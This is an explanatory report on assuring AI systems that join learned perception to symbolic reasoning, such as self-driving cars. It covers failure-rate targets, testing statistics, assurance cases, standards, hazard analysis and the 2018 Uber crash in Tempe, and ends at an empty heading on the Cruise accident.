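# High-Assurance AI for Systems That Combine Learned Perception with Symbolic Reasoning

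## Systems that perceive by learning and reason by rules

High-assurance AI is the branch of engineering that deals with AI systems that must almost never fail in a harmful way, and with the evidence that would justify believing they won't. Its standards come from older technology, such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Many of the AI systems that might need to meet those standards, including self-driving cars, combine a neural network with explicit rules or a planner. The neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples, turns camera or radar data into symbols such as "pedestrian" or "red light". The rules or planner then determine what to do based on those symbols. These systems are difficult to assure mostly because engineers can't understand the network by reading its millions of weights one at a time, as they can with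 the rules.

### From a camera image to an action

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, explains such systems with a simplified driving task. The system must decide from a camera image whether the car may proceed. Its one rule is to stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present.

The image goes first to the concept extractor, a neural network that maps raw pixels to concepts, which are symbols with intended meanings. In this task, the extractor assigns a probability to each of three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian). For one image, it might assign 0.9 to red light, 0.2 to pedestrian and 0.1 to green light.

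These values go into what Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the local model, the system's current picture of the objects and conditions around it. In the toy task, the local model has three entries. In a real car, it would hold the road layout, obstructions, signs and signals, the positions of other road users, and some estimate of their intentions.

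The reasoning module takes over from here. It is the explicit part of the system, and it derives a decision from the concepts. One common method considers every combination of concept values, works out how probable each combination is, and asks which action the rule allows in each. The green light plays no part in the rule, so four combinations matter. If the extractor treats its concepts as independent, their probabilities simply multiply:

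| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, so the system stops. In general form, with x for the image, c for a full set of concept values, y for the action and K for the rule, the calculation is

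p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) · Σ_c 1{(c, y) satisfies K} · p(c | x)

The term in braces equals 1 when the combination satisfies the rule and 0 when it doesn't. Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the driving task Z is 1, because each combination allows exactly one action. The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no concept, so thirty concepts give more than a billion. Practical systems such as DeepProbLog, a programming language for this kind of reasoning, therefore compile the rule into a more compact form before computing the sum.

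Suppose instead that the light is not red and the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.1, while "pedestrian" stays at 0.2. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. A system that picks the most probable action would drive on despite estimating a one-in-five chance that a pedestrian is there, even though the rule is unchanged and the arithmetic is correct. A designer could require much more certainty before the car proceeds, but that would be a further safety decision, which the rule as written doesn't include.

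A real car also needs a domain model, which describes how the things in the local model behave and interact. For a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby include braking, momentum, tyre friction and human reaction time. The reasoning module can use the domain model to predict how the scene will develop, for instance whether someone at the kerb could reach the lane before the car has passed. Engineers may write the domain model by hand, or it may come from machine learning, in which case reasoning has some of the same opacity as perception. In the last stage, action, one part of the system typically plans a manoeuvre and another works the brakes, accelerator and steering to carry it out.

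### Neuro-symbolic systems and cognitive architectures

The driving system is neuro-symbolic: it combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. People use the term loosely, but Mättas, Järv and Tammet define it more strictly than most in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*. They require symbols with defined operations (logical rules, executable programs, planners), and those operations must constrain, check or take part in the system's training or inference. A language model that writes a database query qualifies, provided an explicit engine runs or checks the query, but one that only writes out its reasoning in English does not.

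Even under the strict definition, systems can apply rules at different stages. In the driving example, the system applies them every time the car makes a decision. Other methods use the rule only during training, to penalize outputs that violate it, and then discard it. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the trained network may still break the rule, particularly on images unlike those it has seen. This difference matters greatly for assurance, but the label "neuro-symbolic" doesn't distinguish between the two approaches.

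A cognitive architecture is a fixed structure that organises an agent's perception, memory, reasoning and action, and the agent's knowledge operates within it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) covers the two best-known examples. In both, learning can add knowledge but can't change the modules or the connections between them.

Soar dates from the early 1980s and is intended mainly to support general AI agents. Its working memory holds the current situation, including input from perception. On each cycle, rules that match the contents of working memory fire in parallel to propose and rate possible actions, a fixed procedure selects one, and further rules carry it out. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward while nothing blocks its path. When an object comes within range,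 the rule no longer matches, and Soar withdraws the proposal. The driving rule could easily be written the same way, so that it proposes "proceed" only while working memory contains neither a pedestrian nor a red light. If no proposal is left, or Soar can't choose between several, it registers an impasse and opens a subproblem to reason about what to do.

Researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human thinking. Its rules have access only to a small fixed set of buffers, each holding one bundle of information, and only one rule fires at a time. When several rules match, a learned number called utility helps determine which one fires. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review covering both designs, describes this as separating whether a rule applies from how desirable its result is expected to be. Predicting what an ACT-R agent will do therefore requires knowing its utility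 values as well as its rules.

Neither architecture, in its standard form, does much to interpret a camera image. Salvucci's *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (2006) describes an ACT-R model of a person driving on a multilane highway. The model steers by two points, one in the centre of the lane ten metres ahead and one further off, such as the vanishing point of a straight road or the car in front. It reproduces human steering and gaze fairly well, but it gets its percepts from programmed modules connected to a driving simulator, so it never has to find a car in an image. Oltramari's *A Path Towards High-Level Reasoning Through Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* notes the general assumption behind this design, that some earlier process has already turned sights and sounds into symbols. Oltramari proposes attaching a neural network to ACT-R's perceptual side. The resulting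 system would have the same structure as the driving example, with a far richer reasoning module, and would depend just as much on the network's output.

### How this differs from one large network

The alternative is a network that maps images directly to steering and braking. It may well represent pedestrians somewhere in its weights, but it has no designated place where an engineer can look up an output such as "pedestrian: 0.2".

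Both designs can learn from raw images. Marconato and colleagues credit the hybrid with further benefits that ordinary networks are not designed to provide: developers can make its decisions comply with stated rules, people can trace a decision back to concepts, and other systems can reuse the concept extractor. Suppose the authorities add an exception that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. An engineer can edit the hybrid's rule and keep the extractor, whereas a direct network would probably need new examples and more training.

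There are two problems with this. First, the rule can respond only to things that have a symbol, and in the driving example a fallen tree has none. Second, the symbols that do exist may not mean what their names suggest. Developers often train the whole system on correct actions alone, because labelling every pedestrian and every light in the training images is expensive. The extractor may then learn meanings that differ from the names but still produce the right actions, which is known as a reasoning shortcut. Anyone who reads "red light" in the system's explanation of why it stopped, or reuses that concept under a new rule, is relying on a meaning that the training never enforced.

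### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

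In the driving example, the fault might be a gap in the training images, such as too few people in dark clothing at night. It can lie dormant for months, until such a person steps into the road one evening and the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02. The local model now contains an error. This leads to a failure if the car drives on, but if the traffic light happens to be red, the car stops anyway and no passenger would notice the error.

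Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system in its own right, so the extractor failed that evening when it delivered the wrong probability. At the level of the car, that failure is a component fault, and the car has not failed until it does something wrong on the road.

Under their definition, a system can fail by departing from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Testing against the specification will catch only the first kind of failure.

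### The right requirements, and a system that meets them

Validation means checking whether a system that met its requirements would be safe in the environment where it will operate. Verification means checking whether the system does meet them. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation depends on people's ability to imagine hazards and describe the environment correctly, so it can't be perfectly accurate even in principle.

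The driving rule does badly on validation. Taken literally, it stops the car whenever a pedestrian is visible in the image, so the car would never get along a busy shopping street. It also ignores cyclists. A team could verify flawlessly that the software obeys this rule and still have a useless and dangerous car. (As a teaching example the rule is fine, and its simplicity makes it easy to see where things go wrong.)

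Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks: showing that the detailed specification captures the requirements, that the implementation matches the specification, and that anything else in the software, such as the unused parts of a library, does no harm. The first task is the hard one for a hybrid system. They argue that requirements should mostly describe effects in the world, such as the car stopping when a person is in its way. The reasoning module's specification instead describes symbols, such as outputting "stop" when "pedestrian" is true. Meeting that specification satisfies the requirement only if "pedestrian" is true whenever a person is in the way, and the rules cannot establish that.

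Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that a system will fail harmfully no more often than a stated bound. The bound might be once in a million demands or, for the high assurance that airliners require, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The justification is usually an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to the claim.

Assurance requires more than good average performance. Suppose a new extractor misses one pedestrian in 10,000 test images where its predecessor missed one in 1,000. That improvement is real and may save lives, but it was measured on a particular collection of images. For assurance, someone must give reasons to think the rate will hold on the roads where the car will drive, and then show that the resulting harmful failures stay below the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the many efforts to make AI more reliable,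 but hold that this work "does not amount to assurance".

### Rules that can be checked, symbols that are hard to check

Engineers know how to check rules. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues wrote a Soar agent that acts as copilot in an air taxi. When tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable, the agent warns the pilot, who may accept or reject the warning. The team used an automatic translator to turn the agent's rules into input for nuXmv, a model checker, which tests whether a property holds in every state a system can reach. They verified that the agent meets its requirements, and in the process found mistakes in both the design and the requirements.

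The proof covers the agent's rules and takes their inputs as given. A separate Java program compares the position sensors and computes the discrepancy between them, which the agent then uses in its reasoning. This separation is reasonable when the input is a difference between position readings, but much less so when the input is "pedestrian" and comes from a neural network.

The rule side also has unsolved problems. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three toy models from Soar and ACT-R by hand into a form that the model checker nuXmv could accept. They found the work tedious and error-prone, and they left out ACT-R's random memory retrieval and Soar's rule learning to make the models fit. They did not run the checker. Still, these are obstacles of scale and effort, and researchers already know what it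 would mean for the rules to be correct.

The concept extractor's network has no specification to verify it against, because no engineer has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Its developers can show that it works on the examples they have, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong method for guaranteeing that it will work on all similar ones. They judge that joining it to symbolic reasoning does not remove this problem, however well the strengths of the two halves complement each other.

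The reasoning module cannot detect a wrong symbol by inspecting it. Laird explains that in Soar and ACT-R, the architecture processes almost all data by form alone, and a symbol gets its meaning from how the agent derived it from perception and what the agent does with it. A rule that matches "pedestrian" still matches when the extractor has attached the word to a mailbox. Adding a second set of rules to check the first doesn't help if both read the same local model. If the extractor has left out a person in the road, that person is missing from the data both sets use.

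## How much confidence high assurance demands

Safety engineers usually start from the harm and work back to a tolerable failure rate. Under the certification guidance for airliners, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the failure rate this implies. The aircraft of a modern type make between 10^8 and 10^9 flights in total, averaging about ninety minutes each, which comes to as much as 1.5 billion hours in the air. To expect no such failure in that time, the rate can be no higher than about 10^-9 per hour.

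For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the record of human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, with a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car ten times safer would cause about one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 mph, a billion miles takes 33 million hours, so the rate is 3 × 10^-8 per hour, which they round up to 10^-7.

The public may not accept even that. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, said that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think the target could plausibly be a hundred or a thousand times better than human drivers. Human drivers are at roughly 3 × 10^-7 per hour, so the target would be between 3 × 10^-9 and 3 × 10^-10, much the same as for airliners. An accident in San Francisco shows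 how sensitive the matter is. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, which dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although its poor initial response probably contributed.

### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a team tests a system for n hours, sees no failures, and knows nothing else about it. The chance of another n hours without a failure is then about even. To see why, assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and treat every value of λ as equally likely before the test. A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn), so each failure-free hour shifts belief towards the lower rates. The chance of a further m failure-free hours is

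P(no failure in the next m hours) = ∫ e^(−λ(n+m)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + m)

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. When m equals n, the result is one half. When m is ten times n, it is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. With a thousand copies on test, it would still take more than a century. For the milder target of one death per billion miles, a thousand cars driving day and night would need nearly four years without a death. Even then the odds would only be even, and the engineers would have to leave the software unchanged for those four years or show that none of their updates made it worse. If the target were a hundred times better than human drivers, the same test would take nearly forty years.

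The tests also have to be good, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this is very demanding even for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The team must draw its tests at random from the situations the system will meet in service, in the same proportions, and must be able to tell whether the system passed each one. For the driving example, somebody has to know whether each scene really contained a pedestrian. The team also has to argue that the future will resemble the past. An update, a security hole or a slow build-up of data in memory could undermine that argument.

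### What prior confidence adds

Regulators certify airliners without 115,000 years of testing, and the airliners' safety record justifies this. The even-bet rule applies only when testers know nothing else about the system. Aircraft engineers have examined the design and its construction and have reasons to believe that it contains few faults or none, and a system without faults won't fail however long it runs.

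A method called conservative Bayesian inference turns such beliefs into predictions. Suppose the engineers are 95 percent confident that the system has no faults. The other 5 percent covers the possibility that it has some and fails at an unknown rate λ. After n failure-free hours, the chance of another m is

(0.95 + 0.05 e^(−λ(n+m))) / (0.95 + 0.05 e^(−λn))

The method is conservative because it assumes the value of λ that gives the worst answer. When m is ten times n, that value is about one failure every 4n hours, which is low enough for the system to pass the test but high enough for failures to appear later. Even under this assumption, the chance of 10n more failure-free hours is about 96 percent, compared with 9 percent for a team that has only the test result. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with strong prior confidence, n hours of successful testing make another 10n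 failure-free hours likely.

Nearly all of that 96 percent comes from the prior belief. Engineers who are 95 percent sure that a system has no faults are already at least 95 percent sure, before any testing, that it will run for any number of hours without failing. The test mainly rules out faults that would cause frequent failures. The prediction is therefore unjustified if the engineers had no good evidence for their original 95 percent.

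Even with the tenfold gain, a billion hours of use would require 10^8 hours of testing, or about 11,000 years. A second idea, bootstrapping, avoids this by gathering the evidence in stages. The few aircraft in service in the first year might fly 10^5 hours in total. Supporting that takes 10^4 hours of testing, which is about fourteen months on one test rig or six weeks on ten. If the first year passes without a failure, its 10^5 hours support a prediction for the next 10^6, which a larger fleet will fly, and the process repeats.

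Something eventually fails, but the failure need not cause a crash, because the rules for commercial aircraft forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe. Operators report the failure, investigators look for the cause, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order repairs or ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

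Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it where there is justified prior confidence, but even then early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but reply that even the first year's estimate must be low enough to count as safe. They compare this approach to British practice, in which an operator shows that the initial risk is tolerable and then reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

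The reply works as long as the prior confidence is real. A company that puts cars on the road without that confidence, and waits to see what happens, is doing what Koopman objects to. Some of the people it puts at risk are pedestrians who never chose to be early users.

### The assurance case

The prior confidence comes from four tasks. The first is validating the requirements, which includes hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm. The other three are the verification tasks that Bloomfield and Rushby call intent (checking the specification against the requirements), correctness (checking the implementation against the specification) and innocuity (checking that nothing else causes harm). These names come from the Overarching Properties, a scheme that its developers propose as the basis for certifying future civil aircraft in the United States.

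An assurance case joins the results into one argument. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, use the definition from an international standard, under which a case must state its assumptions as well as its claims, argument and evidence. In a small case for the driving example, the top claim might be that the car causes no more than one death per billion miles on the streets where it may drive. Four subclaims would support it:

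| Task | Subclaim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements validation | A car that meets its written requirements stays within the bound | Hazard analysis, accident records, trials |
| Intent | A car that follows its specification stops whenever a person is in its way | Proof that the rule gives "stop" whenever "pedestrian" is true; grounds for believing that "pedestrian" is true whenever a person is in the way |
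| Correctness | The software does what the specification describes | Code review, tests, formal proof |
| Innocuity | Nothing else in the software can delay or cancel braking | Analysis of unused library code, separation of braking from other functions |

The top claim follows if all four subclaims and the assumptions behind them hold. Anyone who doubts it can look for the row that fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes that search compulsory. Whoever writes a case must look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong, and must record them in the case. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new doubt would overturn its conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a father deciding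 whether a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. The case includes testimonials to Tim's driving and a claim that he has never had an accident. A testimonial that mentions a minor collision missing from the official record would defeat that claim. The case also includes nothing about the condition of Tim's car. In this report's driving example, a defeater for the intent row might be that the training images show very few people in dark clothing at night.

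Assurance cases for real systems are long and mostly in ordinary prose, which makes such gaps hard for reviewers to find. Murugesan and colleagues built a tool that records each statement as an object, a property and an environment, translates the whole case into logical rules, and searches it for contradictions and missing support. They tried it on an open-source drone's assurance case, which was organised around intent, correctness and innocuity. The tool can detect conflicting claims but can't check whether the drone's sensors work.

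A case also goes out of date when the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes software that regenerates part of the argument whenever the results of a probabilistic model checker change. The example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand. The framework also covers monitoring in service and later updates, but the team has so far implemented only the design stage.

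### What learned perception blocks

In the driving example, the assurance case fails at intent. Evidence about the rule is easy to get, but the link between "pedestrian" and real people has to hold in all the circumstances the car will meet. For conventional software, engineers establish this kind of property by understanding how the program works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for most learned components. That leaves only testing, which can't demonstrate the required failure rates.

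An engineer could write "output 'pedestrian' whenever a person is in the way" into the specification. That would make intent easy to verify, but it would move the difficulty to correctness, because someone would then have to show that the network meets the specification. Engineers can, however, verify that the car's computer runs the trained network faithfully, including any mistakes it learned.

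Aviation's standards bodies describe the same obstacle in terms of tracing. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of their draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, points out that a machine produces the low-level design of a learned model, and that this design does not trace directly to what the function is for. That also undermines innocuity, since nobody can separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that serve none.

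Validation is harder too, though not entirely because of the network. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) discusses an emergency braking system that must work on open roads, where nobody can list every set of conditions in advance and say what the car should do in each. Conditions also change after the designers have finished. Any system for open roads would face these problems, even one without machine learning. But engineers often choose machine learning because the input is messy and unpredictable, which also makes the required behavior hard to specify, so systems that use machine learning tend to be hard to specify as well.

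Adler and Klaes noted in 2022 that the highest grade in a general industrial safety standard requires a safety function to fail no more than once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. At the time, learned classifiers for common tasks were wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand times, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures to reduce errors. The two rates are at least a factor of ten apart, though they are not directly comparable because a wrong classification does not always lead to harm.

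Newer models are far better and still make elementary mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When the researchers required four correct answers in a row on all four variants, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. (Individual people got 91 percent of the original questions right.)

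The exam tests general-purpose models, not the perception systems in vehicles, and it includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use. But if a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen answers right in only about 61 percent of the groups. The actual figure is 86 percent because the mistakes cluster, with the best models answering most groups perfectly and failing repeatedly on a few. If a car's perception behaved the same way, its average accuracy could be high even though it kept missing people on a particular street or in a particular kind of weather.

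### Standards at the end of 2026

Aviation does not yet have a finished standard for machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish one in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The 2025 draft would allow only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. The draft also goes no higher than level C of aviation's software levels, which grade how bad the consequences of a failure could be and reserve level A for catastrophic ones. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, level C corresponds to a failure rate of around 10^-6, a thousand times higher than the airliner target. Within these limits, developers must set requirements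 for the model's performance and the quality of its data, and must provide more evidence where a failure would be more serious.

Researchers are already studying how to assure systems above the current limit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the Overarching Properties to a neural network that helps line an aircraft up with the runway, a level A function. The system is a worked example for developing the method, which by the paper's own account needs more work before it is robust and practical.

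The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own proposed specifications in November 2025 and another proposed issue of its guidance in June 2026. EASA (2026) expects applicants to explain how they selected and labelled their data, why the data represent the conditions of use, and how well the model performs on new or disturbed inputs. They must also explain how they will detect any decline in performance in service. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will later extend it to knowledge-based and hybrid systems. A system like the one in the driving example would fall under that later extension.

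In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends two older standards, one for malfunctions and one for functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It gives guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in service. But its introduction says that AI is too varied, and changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so developers must construct an assurance argument for their own project. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* as the start of a successor series.

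The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has taken a similar approach to whole self-driving systems. It adopted the first global rules for these systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and its officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. According to the forum's records, collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and reporting from the road than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Manufacturers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, but someone still has to argue which failure rate would meet that requirement.

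## How a perception error becomes a system failure

A wrong symbol does not always cause an accident. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may still stop for a red light. Hazard analysis tries to identify in advance which errors would lead to harm and how. Two established methods are HAZOP, which starts with a deviation in one part of the system and traces its consequences, and STPA, which starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it.

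### Hazard analysis on the driving example

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant pipe by pipe with a list of guidewords, asking what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. In the driving example, the concept "pedestrian" flows from the extractor to the rule, and the team can ask the same kind of question about it:

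| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A person is in the road, but "pedestrian" gets a probability near zero | Dark clothing, or a parked van that hides the person | Drives on unless the light is red |
| Wrong | The extractor takes a person for a mailbox, or a mailbox for a person | Too few similar training images | Drives on, or brakes hard for nothing and risks a collision from behind |
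| Late | The right label arrives a second after the person comes into view | The software waits for several images to agree | At 30 mph, travels another 13 metres before braking |

A car braking firmly from 30 mph, at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), also needs roughly 13 metres to stop, so a one-second delay doubles the total distance. The team would next look for safeguards. The "wrong" row shows why these are hard to choose, because a car that brakes on weaker evidence of a pedestrian will overlook fewer people but brake for more mailboxes.

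HAZOP works best for failures in which a part deviates from what it should do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that all work correctly. Their examples include the Chernobyl accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots and vehicles, whose modules can each behave acceptably but still coordinate badly or prioritize the wrong thing.

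Analysts can look for failures of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. For every command, they ask whether harm could result if the command never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for scenarios in which each unsafe case could occur.

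In the driving example, the loss is a pedestrian's death and the command is "brake". One unsafe case is that no command comes while a person is in the way. Suppose the components have these specifications:

- The extractor must report a visible pedestrian in at least four of any five consecutive images.
- The local model must add a pedestrian after five consecutive reports, so that brief false alarms don't stop the car.
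- The rule must give "stop" whenever the local model contains a pedestrian.
- The brakes must respond within 0.2 seconds of "stop".

Now suppose the extractor misses every fifth image of someone crossing the road. It never produces more than four reports in a row, so the pedestrian never enters the local model, the rule never gives "stop", and the car hits a person whom the extractor detected in 80 percent of the images. Every component has met its specification. The team could fix this by letting the local model accept four reports out of five, though this would cause some extra false alarms. But someone first has to compare the two specifications to notice the problem.

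STPA also covers the people around the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied it to a prescription-drug monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social and organisational hazards in both. For a self-driving car, the control structure would include any safety driver, the remote staff and the managers who supervise them.

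### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's log to describe how the software classified her and predicted her path.

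The car, a modified Volvo, combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and from the object's tracking history (its past recorded positions). A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally have the goal of following that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

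| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Begins; radar estimates her speed | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Lost | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lost | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Available again | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lost at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
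| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lost | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Available again | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Lost | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lost | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. The software had to compare her successive positions to detect this sideways movement, but it stopped using her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. When it kept her in the vehicle or bicycle class long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as it did for other objects in those classes. Its prediction therefore switched between her staying where she was and her travelling alongside the car. Both were wrong, and neither required the planner to brake.

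At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane, and the planner prepared to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, the new prediction put her fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. The software now recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as one requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² each second.

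In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

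Even without the pause, the braking limits would have left little time to slow the car. Only 1.2 seconds remained, and at the permitted rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Judging by the log, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment, braking within those limits would have been just enough, assuming the brakes responded at once.

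### Where the faults lay in Tempe

The perception fault was in classification. The sensors detected the woman about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Fusion, the step that combines detections from different sensors and moments into one tracked object, also had a fault. The radar had estimated her speed at 5.6 seconds, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and had no speed estimate for her. If it had carried over her earlier positions, it could have detected that something was crossing the road even with every label wrong.

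When planning, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The software's requirements did not cover this hazard, although Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported meeting jaywalkers, and it trained those operators using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

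The safety design removed protection the car already had. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

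The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and for rarely checking how operators behaved, even though its cars had cameras.

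The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Much of what went wrong resulted from the design working as Uber intended, and STPA is used to find this kind of problem.

Uber's repairs addressed the same failures. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, treated crossing the road as a possible goal, and braked in emergencies without the pause. Uber also let the braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. However, that version also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation can't show whether keeping her history alone would have been enough.

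### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

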